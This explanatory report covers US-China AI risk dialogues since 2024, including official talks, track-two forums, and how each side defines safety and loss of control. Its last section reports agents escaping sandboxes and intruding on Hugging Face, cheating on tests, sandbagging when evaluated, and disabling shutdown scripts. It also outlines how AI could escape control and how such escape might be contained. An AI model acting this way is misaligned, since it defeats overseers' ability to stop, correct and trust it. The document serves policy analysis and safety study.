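# Catastrophic AI Risks in Chinese-American Expert Dialogues since 2024

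## The official and unofficial dialogues

Since 2024, Chinese and American officials, scientists and scholars have met repeatedly to discuss how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. The dangers they raise include AI systems that people can no longer control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the use of AI in decisions about war. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the two governments compete hard over the technology, which both treat as a source of economic and military strength. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The governments talk to each other directly in a few of these meetings, while participants in the rest speak only for themselves.

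### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats sort such talks by "track". In track one, which is official, delegates speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. In track two, experts and former officials meet without speaking for any government. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes track two as "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts" between private citizens or groups. "Track 1.5" talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend.

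Participants in unofficial, or track two, dialogues cannot make promises for their governments. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one of the longest-running of these dialogues, described their advantages in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said participants explore ideas for policies that might overlap, and governments can take up all or part of an idea, or walk away, with "total deniability". Outside experts have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question, which officials do not. The experts can also start before either government has settled on a position that it then has to defend. Edelman said track two should contribute ideas that officials would otherwise lack, but he did not claim that it has better access than track one.

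The drawback of deniability is that a government has not agreed to anything in a dialogue it can disown, however eminent the people who signed the joint statement.

Unofficial talks carry their own risks, and Guest and Williams focus on two. First, safety knowledge can also make models more capable. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful, including to a rival's military or hackers. Second, a delegate may unintentionally reveal how strong a country is, for instance by mentioning which research its companies are funding. Guest and Williams propose an agenda that avoids most of the danger: how developers test models before release, which "red lines" no developer should cross, how an accident might unfold, and safety methods that add little to a model's abilities.

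Official talks have the authority that track two talks lack, but that authority is spread across many agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies, offices and departments with some part in governing advanced AI, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury. None of them is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy with China about their risks. Responsibility in China is similarly spread across regulators, ministries, security services and the army. So even when the two presidents endorse a dialogue, it is not obvious whom they should send or who would carry out what the delegates agreed.

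Politics limits official talks too, and here the two sides' experts differ in emphasis. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust, much as American and Soviet negotiators could discuss nuclear weapons while distrusting each other. An essay on the website of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) argues that the remaining obstacle is more political than technical, since experts have already worked through many of the technical questions. It says progress requires at least minimal trust, which in practice means no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Many in Washington would see this as a condition for talking, and Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

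### The main forums

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The American participants include Edelman and Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, and the Chinese participants include Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the first official talks in 2024.

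The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West and issue joint statements. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. IDAIS first met in October 2023 and has held five meetings as of 2026. It is not purely Chinese-American, and scientists have more influence in it than former diplomats do.

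The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convene a dialogue on the digital economy that covers AI alongside chips and mobile networks. Former officials, academics and people from industry attended its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee, 2025), the agreed text of that round, calls official contact on these subjects "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and says unofficial (track two) dialogue is often the only working venue for serious exchange. It also recommends a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from changes in U.S.-China relations.

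Some gatherings are harder to classify. The Chinese Communist Party hosted the fifteenth dialogue between Chinese and American political parties in Beijing on 12 November 2026. American party representatives, strategists and business people met Chinese participants from government departments, universities and research institutes. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi received the Americans the next day and urged more dialogue and cooperation on AI. The event comes closest to track 1.5 because serving officials took part without a negotiating mandate, though AI was only one of many topics.

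Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organisation, judged that only two of these dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. For comparison, it put the number of dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone at more than 40.

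The figure of eight covers dialogues with Western countries in general, not only the United States. It counts each series once, so IDAIS appears once although it had already met twice. It probably excludes forums that discuss AI alongside trade or chips, like the National Committee's. Concordia later counted 12, but the total doesn't show how many of the additions are Chinese-American or concern catastrophic risk. The breakdown of participants is more informative than either count. In 2024, Concordia found that most were foreign-policy and military experts, and few were scientists, company representatives, or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity.

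### The official talks since 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to create an official dialogue on AI. The delegations met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the diplomats had not prepared it and the two sides arrived with different expectations of its agenda and outcome. If the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did lay the groundwork, as MacCarthy and Schonander write, it supplied ideas but not an agreed agenda, which only the governments could have settled.

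In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing that agreement. This is hard to reconcile with Hass's account of Geneva, and the public evidence does not show whether the agreement came from the dialogue or from ordinary summit preparation.

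After Geneva, the delegations did not meet again for more than two years. When Xi met President Donald Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025, he said the prospects for cooperation on AI were good but gave no details. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China noted that the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject. Chinese scholars and former officials kept calling for more engagement. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

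A new model seems to have moved Washington. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic made a limited release of Claude Mythos, which could find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. MacCarthy and Schonander describe its effect on the administration as a turning point. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, backed putting AI on the agenda of the next summit, but called the scepticism about official talks, including that of former American officials, "appropriate".

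At that summit, held in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The first exchange took place four months later, in September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it during trade negotiations in the United States. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, called the exchanges during those negotiations candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), spoke of the "first dialogue" on AI, but it meant the first within the trade talks, since the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

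Days later Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch, reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the American version with the Chinese foreign ministry's, which has the same substance but still uses the word "AI".

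Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought these modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

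The leaders' meeting was separate from the November round of the dialogue, although some press coverage treated them as one event. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent presented the November round as a place to share methods of testing models and to set up the alert channel. On the Chinese side, a person involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that the specific issues would wait until November because time had been very short in September. The resulting article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, put a shared grading of AI risks first among those issues, because the two countries cannot coordinate on "major risks" until they agree which risks are major.

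*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as due that month. These announcements do not establish that the delegations met, so no result can be reported.

### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything public about the unofficial meetings comes from participants. The National Committee's dialogue is off the record, as track two dialogues generally are, so that participants can speak freely. Outsiders get the joint statement, sometimes a list of delegates, and whatever participants later say in articles and interviews. A joint statement contains what both sides could accept and leaves out who proposed or resisted each point and what was dropped in drafting. A subject may be missing because nobody raised it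 or because the two sides could not agree.

Participants also have reasons to think well of their own work. Edelman and Hass were defending a dialogue they had spent seven years on, and the National Committee's delegates recommended preserving and increasing track two dialogues. This does not make either group wrong, but Hass's remark that many rounds seem to make no progress before a sudden advance deserves more weight than the general praise, because it goes against his interest.

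The official record is thin. Governments publish their own summaries of a meeting, and these do not always match, as in South Korea in 2025. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions; the public knows of it because Bessent mentioned it in a television interview. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention military systems. Much of the remaining news comes through state-owned Chinese media or VOA, which the American government funds. The Chinese scholars who write most openly about these risks do not state government policy, though according to Concordia's newsletter they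 help shape the domestic debate.

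## What each side means by a catastrophic AI risk

Before the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024, American officials said the delegations would discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety" (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). They expected an exchange of views and no joint statement. Accounts of the talks differ, but most say the delegations talked past each other. More than two years later, Chinese and American experts still define some shared terms differently.

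### The Geneva meeting

The most detailed account comes from the Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four people who attended. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. The newspaper does not name the four or give their nationalities, but the disappointment it describes is the American delegation's.

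Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, would soon transform the world. Losing control of such a system therefore seemed abstract to them, and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading through China's economy.

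Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, he told the newspaper, and many were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair". He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path.

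If Sullivan is right, better evidence could change Chinese officials' minds in later talks, but if Remler is right, their indifference was at least partly a bargaining position that no briefing would have shifted. Both could be right, though, because Remler's evidence concerns engineers in 2026, while Sullivan was describing officials in 2024.

On Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass complained about poor preparation, but he was not at the Geneva talks, having left government long before. The complaint also suits him, since he runs the sort of unofficial dialogue that could do the preparation.

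Other American analysts blame the choice of delegates. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also describes a mismatch.

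The official delegation lists make this account look too simple. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists American delegates from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, led by two policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, names a diplomat as China's co-chair. But it also lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. The lists give institutions, not each delegate's expertise, so the Chinese side may still have sent few people who could discuss how models fail.

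China's public account is blander. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange on risks, governance and economic development. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and it objected to American "restrictions and repression". In its statement, the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported both complaints. Neither government said publicly that the Chinese delegates had called runaway AI theoretical.

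Chinese scholars come closer to explaining what went wrong. In June 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) called the meeting a crucial step and said it emphasised the safety of advanced systems. By November, Sun was less hopeful. *AI*, an article by Sun and Zhang (2024) of Tsinghua CISS, lists three problems with the official dialogue: the topics become politicised, disputes about sanctions push aside urgent shared risks, and the two governments expect different results. They agree with the Americans that the conversation tends to stall on technology restrictions, but they blame the restrictions themselves, which they say have made China less willing to cooperate.

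In both sides' accounts, export controls were an obstacle. The claim that China dismissed the danger comes from the newspaper's four sources and Sullivan, and no Chinese delegate seems to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

### Safety, security and "super intelligence"

Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" concerns accidents and faults, such as a model doing something its developers never intended, while "security" concerns enemies, such as a hacker who steals the model.

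Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, writes in English in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries are converging on the importance of "AI safety and security" (Xiao, 2026). The Chinese translator turns the whole phrase into "AI *anquan*", then soon afterwards uses *anquan* for "safety" alone. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* has therefore not yet said whether they mean accidents, attackers or both.

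The official phrase "secure and controllable" is ambiguous in the same way. Xi used it in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xiao reports that Xi called there for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, for preventing malicious use, and for AI to remain "always under human control". That list covers almost everything that could go wrong, whereas an American might use "secure" only for protection against hackers and spies.

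*Anquan* also extends to politics. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 standard for generative AI from TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The main risks listed in the standard include content that violates "core Socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The standard also includes a warning to companies about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Most American safety researchers would recognise only the second concern as theirs. Chinese regulators treat both as matters of *anquan* because they regard threats to the state as security threats.

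Safety test results from the two countries can be hard to compare. A Chinese company could report that its model passed a "safety" test that mainly measured whether the model refused to produce forbidden political content. An American reader could easily take the result as evidence about weapons or loss-of-control risks.

Sun and Zhang tried to separate safety from security by proposing that the governments discuss "technological safety" and "application security". Technological safety covers biased algorithms, vulnerable models and dangers that arise as models develop. Application security covers misuse by non-state actors and the militarisation of AI, but also unemployment caused by automation, which English speakers would not usually call a security problem. So even when Chinese scholars use both English words, they may not distinguish them as Americans expect.

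Some Chinese experts also worry about how broad the term is. AI Safety in China quotes one who warned that "AI security" should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters.

American official language has also been changing. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao says place safety firmly within national security. In September the White House applied the label "super intelligence" to the dialogue with China.

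The new label is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI that far surpasses people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences used it in this sense when he warned, in a statement Wasil and Durgin collected, that a future superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. The White House uses the word broadly enough to include an ordinary chatbot. A promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control could therefore apply to a machine that may not exist yet or to software that a bank or an army already uses.

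Dong Ting, a Tsinghua scholar who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thinks such differences are partly strategic. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition". In her view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance of the rules. She still considers the dangers real and wants technical research and contingency plans.

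Her argument helps explain why governments choose certain words, but it works less well for individuals. Several prominent Chinese scientists warn about superintelligence in the terms that Dong attributes to the United States, which few would do if national interest determined how they described the risk.

### Two glossaries and a proposal for grades

By April 2024, members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had decided that they needed a glossary to understand each other's "intended meanings", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The American and Chinese experts wrote separate glossaries, and neither group has to accept the other's definitions. The two teams share mostly the list of terms, although China Daily described the result as a "shared glossary". Dong told the newspaper that the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently".

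Both the American glossary of August 2024 and its first Chinese companion, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), open with weapons and weapon systems. The subject widened at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where participants proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added nine terms to their glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

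Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives an unusually exact American definition of catastrophic risk. The event must permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately, though not necessarily permanently, unusable. The glossary uses the same percentages to define existential risk, but applies them to the whole world.

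The numbers in the glossary's definition of catastrophic risk make it easier to test, but they produce some odd results. A pandemic that killed a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, would not count as catastrophic unless it also left many survivors permanently ill. The definition also sets no minimum duration, so a cyberattack that switched off half the country's infrastructure for an afternoon would count. The glossary defines existential risk more loosely than most writers, who reserve the term for human extinction or irreversible collapse. The glossary is unofficial, and its authors expect to revise it.

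The two teams' definitions of "loss of control" differ more than they first appear. The American experts mean that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, a professor of military law. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he built one from the ordinary meaning of "control" and official documents. Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene, or if it fails to pursue the objectives they intended.

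Because of that "or", Li's definition covers far more cases. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and its operator notices and switches it off, Li could call this a loss of control, since the system did not do what people intended. Under the American definition it is a malfunction, because the operator could oversee the system and stop it.

Li also includes a danger that Americans would put in a different category. Drawing on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document, he speaks of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as when terrorists use an AI model to learn how to make them. The knowledge has escaped control in this scenario, even though the model may be working exactly as designed and obeying its user.

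Li then suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. A company that gives an AI agent a general goal and lets it choose the steps might have overall control but not effective control. The difference would matter if the agent did something harmful that nobody had ordered.

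Experts who agree on terms must still decide when a danger is serious enough for governments to act. Participants in IDAIS proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, prefers graded "risk changes and response levels" to fixed red lines.

Liu's approach has merit because a model's abilities usually improve by degrees, and governments could respond to a worrying change before a model reached the prohibited level. But a scale requires more agreement than a ban does. The two countries would need similar tests, similar thresholds and a way to settle disputes over the results, and a government could argue for a lower grade whenever a higher one was inconvenient. Asia Society found that responsibility for testing models is scattered in both countries, so it is hard to see who would assign the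 grades.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Xiao proposes to organise the official talks around misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries.

She considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological threats. The governments might agree which infrastructure deserves special protection, or draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. A joint technical group on malfunctions could compare ways of testing models before release, classifying risks and reporting incidents. She uses "systemic risks" to mean effects on society as a whole, and suggests starting with children, jobs and education because these are the least politically sensitive. These topics may help build goodwill, but as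 she describes them they are not catastrophic risks in the sense of mass death or the collapse of vital infrastructure.

Sorting dangers by cause works well for simple cases. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is misusing it, while a model that writes defective code for a power station has malfunctioned. MacCarthy and Schonander include this sort of malfunction among the risks that could cause catastrophic harm, and their example doesn't require a model to resist human control.

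Xiao mentions an incident that is harder to classify. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People contained it with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. For OpenAI this was a malfunction, since nobody appears to have intended the escape. Hugging Face could reasonably have treated it as an intrusion, and its engineers would not have known at first whether a person was behind it. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on how long people were unable to direct or stop the agent.

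Xiao classifies terrorists' access to weapons knowledge as misuse, while Li classifies it as loss of control. This disagreement is within one institution, Tsinghua CISS, so it cannot be a simple difference between Chinese and American thinking. It could still cause trouble in a negotiation if the governments set up separate working groups on misuse and loss of control, because the two delegations might send their weapons experts to different groups.

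Misuse by governments is a more serious gap. The International AI Safety Report covers malicious use in general, while Xiao includes only malicious use by non-state actors. This limit makes diplomatic sense, because both governments can oppose terrorists without accusing each other. But it excludes the American complaint in Geneva that China itself was misusing AI, and it would also exclude a Chinese complaint about American cyber operations. Sun and Zhang's category of "application security" leaves more room for such cases because it includes risks from dealings between states.

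The two sides also classify political content differently. If someone uses a chatbot to write a call for the overthrow of the Communist Party, a Chinese regulator sees a misuse that threatens the state, while an American would normally see political speech. The two delegations could agree that misuse by non-state actors is dangerous and still disagree about this example, so a joint list would need to name particular acts, such as attacking hospitals or making pathogens.

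### Two comparisons of Chinese and American views

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure or illustrate how far the two countries' views overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, companies' white papers and technical reports on new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on documents meant for each country's domestic audience.

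The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and extracted 430 relevant quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They assigned each quotation to one or more categories of risk or governance, adapted from a Georgetown University classification. Two of them independently graded the overlap in each category, then settled their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

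| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

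Agreement on risks is strongest for ordinary product quality, meaning whether a system works properly and whether users can find out how it operates. Catastrophic dangers appear mostly under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement was graded moderate. That grade combines very different results, which a negotiator would need to see separately. The overlap on weapons was fairly strong. Concern about AI's power to persuade people was common in American documents but limited in Chinese ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of such models in the United States.

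The mix of documents also limits the comparison. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations but only 22 of the 189 American ones. About 85% of the American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. To a considerable extent, then, the comparison is between Chinese companies and the Biden administration. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they had coded the passages, and they acknowledge that this sort of coding requires interpretation.

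Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements on AGI and extreme risk, prioritizing those by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. Their Chinese-language searches used terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found experts in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Their sources included computer scientists at Peking University and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, one of the IDAIS conveners. The clearest difference they noted was the Chinese concern with forbidden speech.

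They did not take a systematic sample or claim to. Because they looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, they could show that such people exist in both countries, but not how common or influential they are. Their American examples also include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian professor who testified to the US Senate. They describe the Chinese scholars who speak of existential risk as an influential minority.

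These findings are consistent with the American account of Geneva. Some Chinese scientists could have been deeply worried about runaway AI in May 2024 while the officials in the Chinese delegation thought it remote. Sullivan was describing the government's view, and Wasil and Durgin sought out the people most likely to disagree with that view.

### Changes since 2024

Both studies describe the situation before Trump returned to office. Siddiqui and colleagues rely on Biden's executive order for many of their American quotations, and Trump rescinded it after they had finished their analysis. They added a warning about this and noted that the new administration avoided the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said in early 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The orders of June 2026 brought many of the same dangers back into American policy under the name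 of security, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use.

Chinese official language moved in the other direction. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and a new Chinese AI safety body started work that February. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as Li quotes it, describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. A Chinese delegate would find it difficult to dismiss that scenario as an abstract American concern now that it appears in a Chinese policy document.

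Scientists have also become more outspoken. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, another IDAIS convener, as saying in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has an obvious reason to collect such remarks, and the people it quotes were already worried in 2023 and 2024.

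Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Singer concludes that serious concern about extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". Such tests take money and skilled staff, so they show more commitment than a speech does. But they show only what a laboratory takes seriously, and the people who changed the subject in Geneva were government delegates. Xiao herself was cautious about the government's intentions. In September 2026 she wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

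## Loss of human control over AI systems

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct it, restrain it or shut it down. Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed this danger as academic. By September 2026 a Chinese standards committee was citing reports of models that refused to shut down and broke out of their test environments.

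Loss of control over an AI system means that its operator can no longer step in to stop it. This differs from misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm deliberately, and from an ordinary malfunction, in which nobody intends the harm and the operator can still step in. If a bank's trading program makes a series of ruinous trades and the bank shuts it down, the program has malfunctioned. If the program has copied itself to computers the bank doesn't know about and keeps trading from there, the bank has lost control of it. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a criminal who orders an AI agent to spread across the internet may later be unable to stop it.

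In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, divides loss of control into three grades by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. A "deviation" is a departure from what people intended that does limited harm. "Bounded" loss of control is serious, but people can eventually end it. "Strict" loss of control is serious and people cannot end it. Most of the incidents that Chinese and American experts cite are deviations, while most of the fear concerns strict loss of control, so much of the disagreement is about whether deviations are evidence for the strict form.

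### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has four premises: AI systems may gain the abilities needed to escape control, pursue aims their makers did not intend, hide those aims, and then resist correction.

To escape human control, an AI system would need abilities such as planning over long periods, breaking into computers, copying software to new machines and obtaining the money or computing power to keep running. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for several such abilities, including self-replication, strategic deception and unsupervised AI research. It sets "yellow lines" below its red lines as early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update on those tests, also proposes ways to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems.

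The most common Chinese objection to this premise is about timing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, accepts that the harm could be very severe but thinks it unlikely in the near term. This is an argument for doing other things first, and it gets weaker as models improve. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Escaping from a sandbox is still much easier than surviving for months while engineers and governments try to stop the model.

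The second premise rests on how developers train models. They reward results they can measure, such as a passed test, and a model may learn to get the result without serving the purpose behind it. This can happen even when the model knows what people want, because knowing that is different from being trained to act on it. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recalls that many observers found the old example of a machine told to make paper clips, which turns the whole world into paper-clip factories, silly. They thought a truly intelligent system would weigh other moral considerations, or at least ask whether anyone really wanted that. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test in the escape that ended in an intrusion at Hugging Face, and by National Law Review's account they cheated even though they knew they should not.

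The argument that humans could lose control of AI systems doesn't require AI to be conscious. Some Chinese official texts describe a future AI that develops self-awareness and seeks power, which could lead readers who doubt that machines can be conscious to reject the whole argument. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes a simpler case, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules to complete it and attacks a computer system on its own initiative.

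Concealment, the third premise, matters because developers rely on tests to check the other three. TC260 cites industry reports of models that recognised they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. In many cases the model may only be reacting to an odd prompt in an artificial test, with no long-term plan to deceive anybody, but the tester still gets a misleading score. A more serious problem is that the premise can become impossible to refute, since good behaviour might always be a disguise. Researchers try to get around this by examining a model's internal workings or its written reasoning. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for an American safety index gave companies credit for both methods but judged existing measures inadequate to contain a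 sufficiently capable system.

An AI system with any task has some reason to resist correction, since it cannot finish the task if someone switches it off. TC260 cites models that were told to shut down but rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working. An operator who needs the system to stop has much the same problem even if, as a sceptic might argue, the model was only following instructions poorly by putting its first order ahead of its second.

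People can stop an AI system by cutting the power if it runs in one place and its operators notice the problem in time. OpenAI did not detect what its agents were doing until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking the attack. With open-weight models there may be no single place to cut the power, and TC260 acknowledges that their developers cannot update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules. Chinese companies favour open weights and the leading American ones keep theirs closed, so each country worries more than the other about the problems with its own approach.

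Apollo Research suggests that developers restrict where a system works, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, which would help even if they cannot make its aims reliable. The Chinese approach to agents is similar. The Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that a 90-page TC260 study of agents included limits on their autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene. Such limits have a commercial drawback, because an agent with few permissions is less useful.

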